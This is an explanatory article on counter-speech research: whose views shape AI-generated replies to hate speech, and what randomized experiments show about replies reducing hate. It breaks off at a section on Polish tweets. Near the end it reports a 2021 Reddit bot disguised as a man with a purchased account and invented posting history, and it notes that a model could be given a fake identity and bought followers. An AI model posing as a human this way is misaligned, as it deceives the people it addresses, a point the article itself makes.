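Researchers make most of the decisions about who rates replies, what questions the raters answer and which hateful posts they see, often by reusing an earlier team's choices. Dinkar and colleagues think this gives too little say to the people targeted by hate speech and the organisations that support them. Their 2025 paper combines a review of 74 computer science studies with advice from five British charities on how to answer real abuse.

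### Five decisions

On a platform, policy staff define hate speech, and moderators or labellers apply the definition. In a research project, whoever labelled or wrote the posts decides what counts as hateful. In the Reddit and Gab dataset, a post counted as hateful if at least two of three online workers said it was, and everyone who has since trained a model on that dataset has relied on their judgments.

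The makers of a dataset also decide which groups it covers. Multi-Target CONAN sorts its posts into attacks on disabled people, Jews, LGBT+ people, migrants, Muslims, people of colour, women and "others". Damo and colleagues searched for the same groups when they collected UN and EU documents for their retrieval system. Schmidt and Koch (2026), in *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*, tested a writing tool on one post from each category. Researchers in 2026 were therefore still using a 2021 list of groups, which puts attacks on old or Romani people under "others".

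Developers usually pick the strategy when they write the prompt. If they don't name one, the model's training determines it, so the company that trained the model has in effect made the choice. People who answer falsehoods and hate for a living disagree on strategy. Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026), in *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, gave a language model two sets of professional rules. The NGO rules recommend empathy with the fears behind a hateful post, while the fact-checkers' code calls for precise, unemotional language. "I get the worry about money" would therefore be an acceptable reply to the refugee comment from an NGO operator but not from a fact-checker.

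Raters decide which finished replies are good, but they can only answer the questions on the form. If the form asks only about politeness and relevance, a refugee rating a polite, relevant reply has nowhere to write that it made her feel like a charity case.

Researchers also define success, and their definition may not suit the people targeted by the hate speech. Hong and colleagues, for example, rewarded a model for replies that were likely to bring the poster back with a comment that wasn't hateful, but a refugee reading the thread might prefer that the poster not come back at all.

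### What the 74 studies did

In March 2025, Dinkar and colleagues searched DBLP, a computer science bibliography, for eleven terms, including "counterspeech" and "counter-narratives". They kept studies that collected, generated or analysed counter-speech and left out surveys of the field.

Nearly half of the studies took hateful posts or replies from an existing dataset, and 66% of those used some version of CONAN. Very few studies asked specialists such as NGO staff to write new replies, which was the least common way of getting them. In 26 studies, the authors or other academics labelled or evaluated the counter-speech. About 43% of the studies didn't mention which group the hateful posts attacked. Most of the others didn't use this information in their design, analysis or evaluation.

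Researchers can only compare two generators fairly if they test them on the same posts, so they have good reason to reuse data. But each time they do, they also adopt earlier decisions about what counts as hate and what a reply should sound like. And if they don't record whom a post attacks, they can't readily ask anyone from that group about the reply.

Dinkar and colleagues describe a downturn in stakeholder participation. Their tables mark ten of the 74 studies as involving stakeholders, nine of them because NGO workers took part. By year, that is six of the 23 studies up to 2022 and four of the 51 since then. One of those four is *Counterspeakers' Perspectives* (2024), a study run with an NGO on what people who answer hate want from AI tools. The number of such projects has fallen only slightly, while the total number of studies has more than doubled. Researchers can now write a paper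 on counter-speech with a free dataset and a language model, without contacting an NGO.

The reviewers also graded how much say outsiders had. In participatory design, the people who will use a system or be affected by it help design it. On the scale Dinkar and colleagues borrowed, researchers can consult these people, include them, collaborate with them or let them own the project. They rated six studies "consult" and four more "consult/include" with a question mark. They rated no study higher.

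### Who counts as an expert?

Many of these papers report that "experts" wrote or judged the replies, but they use the word in two quite different ways. In CONAN and several later projects, an expert is an NGO worker, as opposed to an online worker without training. In other papers, an expert is someone who knows computer science, language technology or linguistics. A reader may picture a person who answers hate every week when the paper means a doctoral student. (A few papers also use the word for professional translators, which at least causes no confusion.)

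The five experts who found half of the human-written replies unsuitable in the CSEval test were academic experts. Researchers have continued to use the word "expert" loosely since the review. For the evaluation of FIRE in August 2026, Nath and colleagues describe their 30 raters as "expert annotators" aged 20 to 35 with "relevant backgrounds". Martone and colleagues distinguished more carefully between practitioners and people with academic training. Twelve NGO operators and eleven fact-checkers edited the model's drafts, and six graduate-level volunteers who knew how to evaluate machine-written text compared the drafts with the edited versions.

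Even people with practical experience apply different standards. Martone and colleagues had NGO operators and fact-checkers edit drafts that followed a mixture of NGO and fact-checking rules. The operators changed 68% of their drafts and the fact-checkers 44%, but the two groups worked on different posts, so some of the gap may come from the drafts. In one draft, about Barack Obama's views on border security, the editor cut a closing sentence about the contributions of immigrants because it broke the fact-checkers' guidelines, though many NGO operators would probably have kept it.

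In a third sense of "expert", which has little to do with a person's job, belonging to the targeted group is part of the expertise. For *Characterizing Network Structure of Anti-Trans Actors on TikTok* (2025), a study that classified posts rather than answering them, the researchers hired "expert data annotators from the trans/nonbinary community".

Dinkar and colleagues don't quite settle which of these people they want to see more of. They define a stakeholder as a person, group or organisation with an interest in the outcome of a decision. Taken literally, this includes the platform, its advertisers and even the person who posted the hate speech. In practice, they gave nearly all their ticks for NGO workers. They wrote "possibly" beside four studies that recruited bystanders, such as people who spent at least six hours a day online and had come across hate speech there.

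Their coding produces at least one odd result. In 2020, Ziems and colleagues had annotators of Asian descent label tweets about Covid-19 that attacked or defended Asian people. The review gave the study a cross because the paper didn't report the annotators' opinions or their own experiences of hate. The cross is defensible, since people who only label tweets have little say in a project, whatever their background. But many of the NGO workers in the ticked studies also worked to the researchers' specifications when they wrote or edited text. A tick therefore means that an organisation's staff took part, but not necessarily anyone from the group under attack.

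### What five charities asked for

For the second half of their study, Dinkar and colleagues held focus groups with five organisations that deal with online gender-based violence, which is abuse that targets people, most often women, because of their gender. End Violence Against Women is a coalition that lobbies the government. Glitch works on online abuse, especially of Black women. Amina runs a helpline for Muslim and other minority women, and Scottish Women's Aid advises victims of domestic abuse. At the Compass Centre, a small rural charity, the researchers met young activists who had survived gender-based violence. The whole exercise took close to two years, according to the version published in May 2026.

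The researchers brought real hateful posts, mostly from X, and took notes while the participants discussed how to respond. The participants asked about details that counter-speech datasets don't record. They wanted to know when the post had gone up, how many people had seen or shared it, and how many followers the poster had. They also asked whether he often posted this way and how well he seemed to know the woman he was attacking.

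Some of this information determines whether to reply at all. Replying to an old post can draw new attention to it, and the person who replies may be risking their safety. Some of the charities have strict policies against engaging with perpetrators.

Participants from End Violence Against Women and the Compass Centre preferred sarcasm or shaming when the poster had a large following. They would be kinder to someone without one, who might be a young person at risk of further radicalisation. Glitch's participants added that there is little educational material for young men who feel alienated.

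End Violence Against Women also suggested that a single response address each audience differently, by shutting down or ignoring the perpetrator, offering the target support, and explaining to bystanders what is wrong with the post. As far as Dinkar and colleagues know, no counter-speech dataset records which of the three a reply addresses. A model trained on the existing datasets can learn to denounce a post or joke about it, but it gets no examples of when to address the woman who was insulted instead of the poster.

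Amina and Scottish Women's Aid described a kind of abuse that a public reply is badly suited to. In small communities and ethnic minority groups, the perpetrator often knows the target and tries to isolate her by spreading lies or private images among people she knows. A dogpile, in which a crowd of strangers attacks one person, calls for a different response. Dinkar and colleagues suggest that a generator might need to put quantity before quality in these cases. That would be risky, because many mediocre machine replies could crowd out the target's own supporters and keep the thread at the top of people's feeds.

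Everyone in the Compass Centre group wanted readers to know when a bot had written a reply. They also agreed that the bot shouldn't present itself as a woman, because posters would ignore it or take it less seriously. Some proposed a male persona, which sexist posters might listen to, and others wanted no gender. End Violence Against Women worried that a bot could confirm the stereotype of the humourless "feminazi" and preferred the bot to be funny.

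### How context changes a reply

Suppose a local newspaper posts a photo of a newly elected councillor, and a man comments, "We all know how she got that seat." The comment contains no slur, and a classifier would probably miss it. A language model that sees only those words might reply, "Women in politics deserve respect. Let's focus on her qualifications." Most raters would find that polite and relevant.

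Now suppose the man has 200,000 followers and commented twenty minutes ago. A reply that follows the focus groups' advice could mock him: "Yes, 2,314 people voted for her. It's called an election." He is unlikely to reconsider, but his followers will see somebody answer back.

The same joke could backfire badly if the commenter is a sixteen-year-old with forty followers, because it might humiliate him and make him more receptive to people who tell him that women despise him. The participants would rather get him to reflect, for example by asking, "What if this was your sister?" A reply based on that question might read, "If your sister won something, would you want people writing that under her photo?" Many feminists dislike this argument because it asks a boy to respect a woman as somebody's relative, so even this gentle reply requires someone to make a choice.

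Or the commenter could be the councillor's former partner, who has been posting about her for weeks. A witty public reply would then spread the rumour among her neighbours and might provoke him. A charity could write to her privately instead: "We've seen the comments under the photo. If you'd like help reporting them, or just someone to talk to, here's our number."

And if the comment is three years old and six people have seen it, the best reply is probably none.

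All these cases start from the same sentence, so a model trained only on sentences couldn't learn to tell them apart. Researchers who gave a generator more context, as Cima and colleagues did on Reddit, supplied the thread and the poster's earlier comments, but not the poster's reach or relationship to the target, which the charities cared about most.

A platform could easily add some of this context. It already has the age of a post, its view count and the author's follower count, and a current language model could take them into account if a developer put them in the prompt. But follower counts are a crude guide to who the author is, since some dangerous men have only twelve followers and some sixteen-year-olds have 50,000.

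Relationships between poster and target are harder to identify. Dinkar and colleagues suggest that repeated abuse within one conversation may reveal a connection, though they admit that this is difficult to determine. To identify a former partner reliably, a system would have to search both people's accounts, perhaps including old photos and private messages. Many of the non-profits whose texts Parker and Ruths read already accuse platforms of surveillance, and a woman who is hiding from her ex may not want software to work out who he is. Asking her would be simpler, but an automatic system would have to contact her about every insult.

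Following the charities' advice also makes a reply longer. Damo and colleagues limit their system to two sentences because social media posts are short. A message that dismisses the poster, comforts the target and educates everyone else won't fit in two sentences. Separate messages would work better, and the one to the target may be better sent privately.

### Charity staff and the people they support

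The abstract of the paper by Dinkar and colleagues refers to "communities most impacted by toxic online content", but most of the paper's evidence about what these communities want comes from organisations. Staff may or may not belong to the group they support. The activists at the Compass Centre did, but an operator who answered anti-Muslim posts for CONAN didn't have to be Muslim.

Staff at support organisations have seen hundreds of cases, while a target may have seen only her own. They also know the law and how abuse usually escalates. But helpline advisers mainly hear from people who call, so they may know less about targets who don't. Organisations also have their own interests, such as protecting staff, keeping their funding and avoiding legal trouble. A rule against engaging with perpetrators may therefore be sensible for a small charity even if it is wrong for a target who badly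 wants to answer back.

The people under attack should decide some questions about a reply. If a Muslim woman says that a reply patronises her, no outsider is in a position to correct her. But neither she nor the charity can say with the same authority whether the reply will change the poster's mind, which has to be tested by experiment. Much of the argument over participation would be easier to settle if researchers said which of these questions they were asking people to decide.

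Damo and colleagues provide some evidence that people outside the targeted groups rate replies more favorably. They tested replies written with and without retrieval, and compared the ratings of participants who identified with a targeted group with those of the other participants. The table shows the share of replies that each group of participants considered effective and the average factuality score, from 1 to 3.

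| | Members of a targeted group | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Effective, without retrieval | 43% | 53% |
| Effective, with retrieval | 68% | 71% |
| Factuality, without retrieval | 1.71 | 2.01 |
| Factuality, with retrieval | 2.25 | 2.50 |

Members also gave lower average scores for relevance, fluency and strength of argument. A developer who consulted only outsiders would have overrated every kind of reply, especially those without retrieved facts.

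But the study had only 26 participants, and it counted as a member anyone who identified with any of the groups attacked in the test. Thirteen were women, five LGBT+, four migrants, two Muslim and one a person of colour, and some belonged to more than one category. A woman who rated a reply to an antisemitic post therefore counted as a member, although the post didn't attack her. When the researchers accounted for the type of reply and the post, membership alone no longer explained the difference. The result is a good reason to run a larger study in which Jews judge the replies to antisemitism and Muslims the replies to Islamophobia.

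Members of a group also disagree with each other. The young activists at the Compass Centre were similar in age, came from the same region and had all experienced violence, but they couldn't agree on whether a bot should be male. Larger groups will be more divided. Some refugees would want a reply to stress how hard they work, while others would be insulted by the suggestion that they must earn their welcome. *Exploring AI Counterspeech Tools for Content Moderation*, a blog post by the research group Pulse Lab, recommends considering the cultures of the country, the platform and the particular community, but these can conflict.

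Majority votes among members don't solve this. If 60% of a panel of refugees like the sympathetic reply to the benefits comment, a system that always sends it will speak for the other 40% in words they reject. Researchers could at least publish the disagreement, which an average score hides, so that whoever uses the system can see what they are choosing.

### Does participation make replies better?

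Dinkar and colleagues held the focus groups and drew up recommendations, but they say they didn't test whether advice from stakeholders makes counter-speech more effective. Nobody has shown that a generator does more good when it is given the poster's follower count.

One result seems to point the other way. Damo and colleagues included replies from Multi-Target CONAN, one of the datasets with a tick for NGO involvement, among the nine replies to each post. Out of 260 times, participants judged the Multi-Target CONAN replies effective 48 times, about a third as often as GPT-4o-mini's replies without retrieval, and picked them as the best reply 7 times. The raters included members of affected groups, so the result doesn't just reflect academics preferring academic prose.

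This is weak evidence against participation, though. Most of that dataset is edited GPT-2 output, so the raters were largely comparing an old model with much newer ones. The rating form also favored replies that added facts, and many of the old replies are short appeals to fairness. The comparison does show that a team can't rely on NGO involvement in 2021 as proof that its replies are good today.

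The charities' advice also has a narrow base. It concerns one kind of hate in one country, and only one worker from Scottish Women's Aid took part. Some of it should apply to other kinds of hate. Replying to an old, unnoticed comment about refugees could revive it, just as with a sexist one. The advice about perpetrators who know their targets matters less for the refugee comment, which attacks a whole group and whose author may never have met a refugee. Dinkar and colleagues warn that they may have missed the views of religious and LGBTQ+ groups.

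Consultation also takes more resources than most research teams can easily provide. Jones and colleagues, who built one of the early language-model judges, said they used online workers partly because they had no direct access to NGO operators. Even with 23 professionals on board, Martone and colleagues needed about five person-months to prepare guidelines, documents and hateful claims, followed by 44 hours of editing for 324 replies. Participants also have to read abuse aimed at people like themselves. Dinkar and colleagues paid the charities for their time, but not every project does.

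One argument for consulting people is fairness, and it doesn't depend on any of these results. A public reply in defence of refugees is made on their behalf, usually without their knowledge, and people have some claim to a say in what others publish in their name. That would hold even if consultation did nothing to reduce the poster's hostility. But researchers who rely on this argument shouldn't also promise funders that participation will make the replies work better.

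### What newer projects have done

Several projects since the review have focused on particular groups but given them little say in decisions. *Beyond Generic Responses* (2026) argues that generic replies often fail to meet the needs of the people under attack, and adds special words for each group to the model's vocabulary. It evaluates the results with automatic scores and a language model as a judge. A special word can mark a post as an attack on disabled people without giving the model any information about what they would like someone to say.

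Language and culture sometimes bring researchers closer to the group. *Counter-speech generation for homophobic and transphobic social media content in Malayalam* (Prasannan, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2025) addresses a shortage of material in the main language of the Indian state of Kerala. Two volunteers matched 100 hateful posts with replies, many of them in the mix of Malayalam and Latin script that people there use online. Two more volunteers checked the pairs for tone and cultural sensitivity, and the researchers then used ChatGPT and Gemini to expand the set to 5,000.

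The paper describes the first two volunteers as Malayalam speakers "familiar with LGBTQIA+ advocacy". They would catch mistakes that a translator in Europe would miss. But someone can be familiar with advocacy without being gay or trans. The taste of a few volunteers in the first 100 pairs can also influence thousands of later pairs.

A project on a related problem, harmful answers from language models in general, gave a community an earlier and larger role. In *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices*, Ungless, Dev and colleagues (2025) used surveys and focus groups with trans and nonbinary people to list the kinds of harm, then based their guidance for developers on that list. Counter-speech researchers could do the same before they write a rating form. A list drawn up by trans people might include replies that use the wrong pronoun for someone, reveal that they are trans, or defend them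 by calling them brave, which toxicity scores aren't designed to catch.

Schmidt and Koch left the decision to the individual user. Their browser tool asks whether the user is the direct target of the post, a member of the group under attack or an ally. The user must also type in some of their own ideas. The tool then finds the five most similar pairs in Multi-Target CONAN, and a Llama model suggests three replies, which the user can edit or ignore. Ten people tried it, including people with LGBTQ+, Muslim, migrant and racialised identities.

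The model's instructions give first priority to safety rules and the researchers' guidelines for a good reply, second to what the user typed, and last to the retrieved examples. According to interviews with five of the participants, this ranking led the tool to keep producing empathetic replies when some users wanted to express anger or simply disagree.

Suppose a refugee who sees the benefits comment types, "I buried my brother on the way here. Don't you dare tell me why I came." A system that puts its guidelines first might turn this into "I understand your concerns, but many refugees have experienced terrible loss." Participants in the study rated each other's replies on empathy, non-toxicity, relevance, specificity and persuasiveness. These criteria put an angry reply at a disadvantage, even when the anger is justified, and the second version would probably score better on empathy towards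 the poster and non-toxicity. Replies written with the tool had higher averages on all five criteria, with the biggest gain in empathy, which the tool encourages.

The refugee can still delete the suggestion and post her own words, because Schmidt and Koch left the final choice to the user. In a fully automatic system, a reply that followed the researchers' guidelines would have replaced hers before anyone saw it.

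## Does counter-speech written by people reduce hate?

Counter-speech written by people has slightly reduced hate in some experiments. When researchers sent short replies to people who had posted racist tweets, a few more of them deleted the tweet than would have otherwise. There is weaker evidence that they also posted less hate in the following weeks. A machine-written reply has to work at least this well to be worth sending instead.

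### Why researchers assign replies at random

If volunteers answer some hateful comments and the people they answer later post less hate than the people they ignore, the replies may have worked. But the volunteers may also have picked posters who seemed open to persuasion and would have calmed down anyway.

Random assignment avoids this problem. Researchers find people who post hate and randomly choose who gets a reply and who goes into a control group that gets none. With enough people, the two groups will be similar on average in temper, age, politics and everything else, so if they later differ a lot, the reply is probably the cause.

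People assigned to receive a reply don't always get one. *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech* (Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,350 Twitter users, 74 of whom deleted their tweet before the researchers could have replied. Dropping these users only from the reply groups would have made the control group look better than it should. The researchers instead used intention-to-treat analysis, which compares people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they received a reply. This measures the effect of trying to reply to someone, which is usually smaller than the effect of a reply that arrives.

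### Empathy, humour and warnings

Hangartner and colleagues ran their experiment between November 2020 and January 2021. They searched for English tweets containing xenophobic terms or racial slurs, and checked by hand that each attacked immigrants or an ethnic or religious minority. They then replied in public within 24 hours, using six accounts. The accounts had about 100 followers each and gave no sign of their owner's gender, ethnicity or nationality.

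Each user had a 20% chance of getting each of three kinds of reply and a 40% chance of getting none:

- **Empathy**, such as "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this."
- **A warning of consequences**, such as "Hey, remember that your friends and family can see this tweet too."
- **Humour**, in the form of a picture of an animal with a caption such as "Please stop tweeting."

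Users who were sent empathetic replies were 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the original tweet, or about one extra deletion for every 12 users assigned to receive one of these replies. They also sent an average of 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets over the next four weeks than the control group. Humour and warnings showed no consistent effect. Other kinds of humour might still work, since the study tested only one fairly weak kind of joke, a picture of an animal telling the user to stop tweeting.

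### What 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations means

Researchers often report effects like these in standard deviations. A standard deviation (SD) measures how much the people in a sample differ from one another, and

effect in SD = (average with the reply − average without it) / SD

Empathy-based counter-speech reduced new xenophobic tweets by 0.10 SD, or 1.3 tweets, so one SD was about 13 tweets. The Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech*, a short summary of the project, describes the same result as about one-third fewer racist or xenophobic posts, which implies an average of about four in the control group. The effect looks larger as a percentage than in SDs because the SD is about three times the average, which usually means that most people posted little or no hate while a few posted a lot.

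The effect on deletion was 0.21 SD. If an outcome followed a bell curve, a 0.2 SD improvement would mean that a random person who got the reply did better than a random person who didn't about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the reply had no effect.

The evidence for these effects is also weaker than it first appears. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the reply did nothing, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value was 0.009 for deletion and 0.056 for new xenophobic tweets. But the researchers tested six outcomes, and testing more outcomes makes it likelier that one will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-values rose to 0.053 and 0.112. A joint test across several outcomes did find an effect of empathy (p = 0.017), so the empathetic replies probably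 affected at least one of them, but it is less clear which.

Users who got the empathetic reply also sent about 92 fewer tweets of any kind, only one or two of which would have been xenophobic. The share of their tweets that were xenophobic, which the researchers had planned to test, did not fall significantly. Perhaps the reply made some people tweet less in general. That would still reduce hate, but not by persuading them. Hangartner and colleagues say future work should look for such chilling effects.

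### Imagining how the target feels

The same group ran a larger experiment a year later, from November 2021 to January 2022. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, replied to racist or xenophobic tweets by users who were probably based in the United States. They analysed 2,102 users, of whom 632 got no reply. The rest got one of four messages:

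- **Traditional perspective-taking** asked the poster to imagine being, for example, an Asian American who read the tweet.
- **Analogical perspective-taking** asked them to remember the last time someone attacked them on Twitter, and said that their target must feel the same way.
- **Perspective-getting** told them that a friend or colleague of the writer had received tweets like this and that "they hurt every time".
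- **Disapproval** told them that they shouldn't use such language, without mentioning how anyone felt.

The table combines the three perspective messages. Likes and retweets are those the original tweet received in the four weeks after the reply.

| | No reply | Disapproval | Perspective messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who deleted the tweet | 5.1% | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| Xenophobic share of later tweets | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
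| Average likes | 1.98 | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Average retweets | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The perspective messages significantly increased deletion, even after correction (p = 0.012). The increase was 3.6 percentage points, or about one extra deletion for every 28 replies, which is less than half the 8.4 points in the earlier experiment. The two effects are closer in standard deviations (0.14 and 0.21) because deletion was rarer in the second experiment, and a rare yes-or-no outcome has a smaller SD. Deletion was rarer partly because Gennaro and colleagues excluded people who deleted their tweet before a reply could reach them.

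The xenophobic share of later tweets halved, but it was already so low that the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.178 for the perspective messages). The fall in likes was significant before correction (p = 0.040) but not after (p = 0.080), and the fall in retweets was not significant in either case. The researchers counted deleted tweets as having no likes or retweets, but the few extra deletions can't explain much of the gap in likes unless those tweets would have been unusually popular. Other users may have been less willing to endorse a tweet once someone had replied with an objection.

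The analogical message did slightly better than the other two perspective messages, but not significantly. None of the three was significantly better than disapproval. The experiment therefore supports replying with a perspective message over staying silent, but it doesn't show that appealing to empathy works better than telling someone to stop. In a later experiment on X (formerly Twitter), empathetic replies did not work.

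Only 13 of the posters' 418 public replies were apologetic. Another 225 were neutral, and 180 repeated the attack or turned it on the researchers' account. No strategy provoked noticeably more hostility than the others. Someone who deletes a tweet doesn't usually announce it, so volunteers who judged their success by the replies would probably conclude that they were wasting their time.

### Does it matter who replies?

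The experiments described so far used accounts with no visible identity. In a 2015 experiment reported in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, Munger (2016) sent the same message from accounts with different visible identities. His subjects were 242 Twitter users who had directed an anti-Black slur at another person. All were either anonymous or, as far as he could tell, white men. His accounts told 191 of them that such language hurts real people, and the other 51 were the control group.

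The accounts had cartoon profile pictures that differed only in skin colour, with names to match. Some had at most 10 followers, and others had 500 to 550 followers that Munger had bought. He expected white men to listen most to a white man who appeared to have some standing on Twitter.

Only the white accounts with many followers had a significant effect. In the first week, the men they rebuked reduced their use of the slur by 0.26 times a day more than the control group did. Over a month the difference was 0.11 times a day, and by two months Munger could no longer detect a difference. He estimates that the 50 men in this group used the slur 186 fewer times in the month after the reply, or about four fewer times each.

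Slur use also fell in the other three groups, but not significantly. Each group had fewer than 50 men, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect from a Black messenger or one with few followers. Among the 84 men who showed their real name or face, those rebuked by a Black account with few followers used the slur more often afterwards, which suggests that some rebukes may backfire. That comparison had fewer than 20 men per group, and Munger urges caution about it.

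The effect of counter-speech can depend on endorsements as well as on the sender's identity. Siegel and Badaan (2020), in *#No2Sectarianism*, studied 957 Twitter users, about two-thirds of them in the Gulf states, who had used slurs against Shia Muslims. They sent one message to each user outside a control group. The messages appealed to a shared Arab identity, a shared Muslim identity or neither, and some of the identity messages included an endorsement from prominent figures.

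Only the appeal to Muslim identity with an endorsement from religious leaders clearly worked. In the second half of the month after the reply, these users' anti-Shia tweets fell by 6.4 relative to the control group. The same appeal without the endorsement had no significant effect.

The 6.4 figure is hard to interpret, however. The average user had sent only 4.9 anti-Shia tweets in a similar period before the experiment, and the median user had sent one, so a few very prolific posters probably account for most of the difference. By then 162 of the 957 accounts had also dropped out of the data. When Siegel and Badaan counted missing accounts as sending no anti-Shia tweets, the difference shrank to 5.2 but remained significant. They found no significant effect in the first two weeks among users in Yemen, Syria and Iraq. A stranger's rebuke may matter little to people in a war, or the sample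 of 183 users may have been too small to show an effect.

The wording of a rebuke can matter even when the messenger is the same. In *Don't @ Me*, Munger (2021) rebuked people who were uncivil about politics before the 2016 American election, and found that moral appeals worked better than messages without them. The same appeals may not work on people who use racial slurs, which go beyond ordinary political rudeness.

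These results pose a problem for anyone who wants to automate replies. The most effective messengers had a claim to authority with the poster because they seemed to belong to his group and have a following, or because they cited leaders he might respect. A language model has no race, religion or congregation, though a developer could give its account a white man's face and buy it followers, as Munger did. Doing this on a large scale would deceive many people.

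### Celebrities who speak before the hate appears

The largest experiment used adverts instead of replies. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) studied 73,136 X users in Nigeria who had posted, shared or liked hate against Nigerian ethnic groups at least twice. For 20 weeks from November 2023, about half of them could see a 42-second video in their feeds. In it, actors, musicians and a comedian from several ethnic groups asked Nigerians to stop posting hate and said it contributes to violence.

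Hateful posts and reposts fell by 2.5% compared with the control group. This is an intention-to-treat result, and X's advertising system showed the video to only 45.8% of the people assigned to see it. If the video had no effect on people who never saw it, the whole reduction must have come from those who did:

2.5% / 0.458 ≈ 5.5%

The 2.5% figure is the right one for a government that wants to know what a campaign would achieve, because its adverts will miss people too, and 5.5% is right for a psychologist studying how people respond to the video.

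About three-quarters of the reduction lasted through the four months after the campaign, much longer than the effect of Munger's single reply. But users saw the adverts more than 900,000 times in total, or about 50 times for each person reached. The two experiments also differ in many other ways, so repetition alone can't explain the longer effect.

As in the experiment by Hangartner and colleagues, total posting also fell, here by 4.6%, so there is no sign that hate became a smaller part of what people wrote. The effect was concentrated among users whose earlier posts had been less hateful, with no significant effect on the more hateful half. However, accounts lost more of their hateful reposts when a larger share of their audience had been assigned to see the video, so the campaign may have limited the reach of people it did not persuade.

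Jahani and colleagues compared the video only with no video. Nobody saw the same message from an unknown speaker, so the experiment can't show whether the celebrities were necessary.

### Newcomers to hateful forums

Researchers can also study replies that ordinary users have already written. This gives them far more replies, but because the replies were not randomly assigned, it is harder to tell whether they caused any change in hate.

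Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2024) first studied newcomers to 25 hateful Reddit forums in *Hostile Counterspeech Drives Users From Hate Subreddits*. Polite replies had little or no effect, while hostile ones made newcomers about 10% more likely to leave, according to Lee (2024) in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit*, an article from the institute where several of the researchers worked.

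The 2026 version of the study covers 104 hateful forums and no longer supports that conclusion. The researchers used a language model to find newcomers who had posted hate and to identify which replies were counter-speech. They then grouped similar newcomers into 16,513 sets of three, matching them on 13 characteristics, including what they had written, how busy the thread was and how active they had previously been on Reddit. In each set, one newcomer had received counter-speech, one another kind of reply and one no reply.

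Counter-speech was associated with a 2.0% lower chance that a newcomer would post in another thread of the same forum. Hateful replies, which often serve as a welcome in these forums, were associated with a 3.1% higher chance. The result for non-toxic counter-speech alone was also 2.0% lower. Toxic counter-speech alone was associated with more posting, but this could have been due to chance (p = 0.13).

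The more toxic a reply was, the more likely it was to get a toxic answer. Even mild counter-speech got more toxic answers than other equally mild replies. The newer analysis suggests that insults make the thread nastier without driving more people away, although the 2024 result on its own could be taken to mean that insults work.

Matching can only make people similar in ways that researchers have measured. Someone who visits a racist forum for an afternoon to stir up trouble may write a comment that attracts a rebuke, but he would have left anyway. A committed racist who writes a similar comment may get no rebuke and stay for years. Counter-speech would then look effective even if it changed nothing. An effect of 2.0% is small enough that this kind of difference could explain all of it.

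Hickey and colleagues also checked a sample of the replies that the language model had labelled as counter-speech and found that about 19% were something else. They could not tell whether the people who stopped posting in a forum had changed their minds, kept reading without posting or moved to a more extreme site.

*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* also studies existing conversations, in this case more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter over four years from 2015. It reports that plain opinions without insults were followed by the least hate, even when they contained no facts. Such a reply to the comment about refugees and benefits might be, "I'm glad they're coming here." This is encouraging for volunteers, who can write a sentence like that without looking anything up. But people may be more likely to state a plain opinion in a discussion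 that is already fairly calm, and statistical adjustments may not fully remove that difference.

### How high is the bar for a machine?

These experiments didn't test the best replies people can write. Researchers sent stock sentences to strangers, usually once, and didn't continue the conversation. Megan Phelps-Roper left the Westboro Baptist Church after long exchanges with people who got to know her, and no experiment here tested anything like that. If a language model does better than these stock replies, that doesn't show it would do better than a skilled volunteer.

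The measurements also detect some kinds of change better than others. Gennaro and colleagues counted a new tweet as xenophobic only if it contained a word from their list and Perspective API rated it as probably severely toxic. The comment about refugees and benefits would almost certainly not have counted, so a poster who switched from slurs to comments like that would have looked reformed. Deleted tweets are also hard to interpret, because deletion can be a sign of regret, embarrassment or a wish to avoid further replies.

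Twitter has also changed since the reply experiments, which ran between 2015 and early 2022, before Elon Musk bought the company. In the last experiment, Twitter suspended 253 users within four weeks, about a tenth of the original sample, and the researchers had to exclude them from the main analysis. On a platform that suspends fewer people, more of the worst posters would stay, and a stranger's reminder about acceptable language might have less effect.

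Because the effects are small, testing whether a machine does better also requires large samples. A researcher would need roughly 770 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the 5.1% and 8.7% deletion rates. If a model's replies raised the rate from 8.7% to 10%, detecting that improvement over the human-written template would require about 7,900 users in each group, several times the size of any of the reply experiments described here.

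## What happened when machines wrote the replies?

Researchers have rarely sent machine-written replies to people who posted hate and then tracked what those people did next. The results are less encouraging than those for human-written replies. In the largest experiment, on X in 2024, replies that a language model tailored to each post did not clearly improve anything, while a stock warning may have helped a little.

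### A Reddit bot before language models

The first test predates ChatGPT. In *Artificial intelligence against hate*, Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues (2021) ran a bot for about six months on two Reddit forums, one about men's rights and one for questions people are too embarrassed to ask elsewhere. When software detected a personal attack, the bot replied three to six minutes later with a message assembled from ready-made parts, such as "i hear you, bro" followed by a request for kinder words.

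The researchers disguised the bot as a man. They bought it an account with a posting history, and one of them used the account to chat about octopuses and recommend jazz albums on other forums.

The bot voiced disapproval, appealed to general norms of respect, or drew attention to the feelings of the person attacked. Among the 454 users it answered, personal attacks fell from 2.1–2.5% of comments in the 60 days before the reply to 1.4–2.0% in the 60 days after. Among 437 users of other forums, who got no reply, the share rose from 1.9% to 2.0%. None of the three messages worked significantly better than the others.

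But the researchers didn't assign replies at random. Anything else that calmed those two forums in those months would look like an effect of the bot, and the users it answered were already slightly more aggressive, so they had more room to improve. The study also left out anyone who posted fewer comments after the reply than before it, whether they had thought better of their behavior or just felt unwelcome. And it looked at personal attacks, which aren't necessarily hate speech.

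### Fewer likes under Polish tweets

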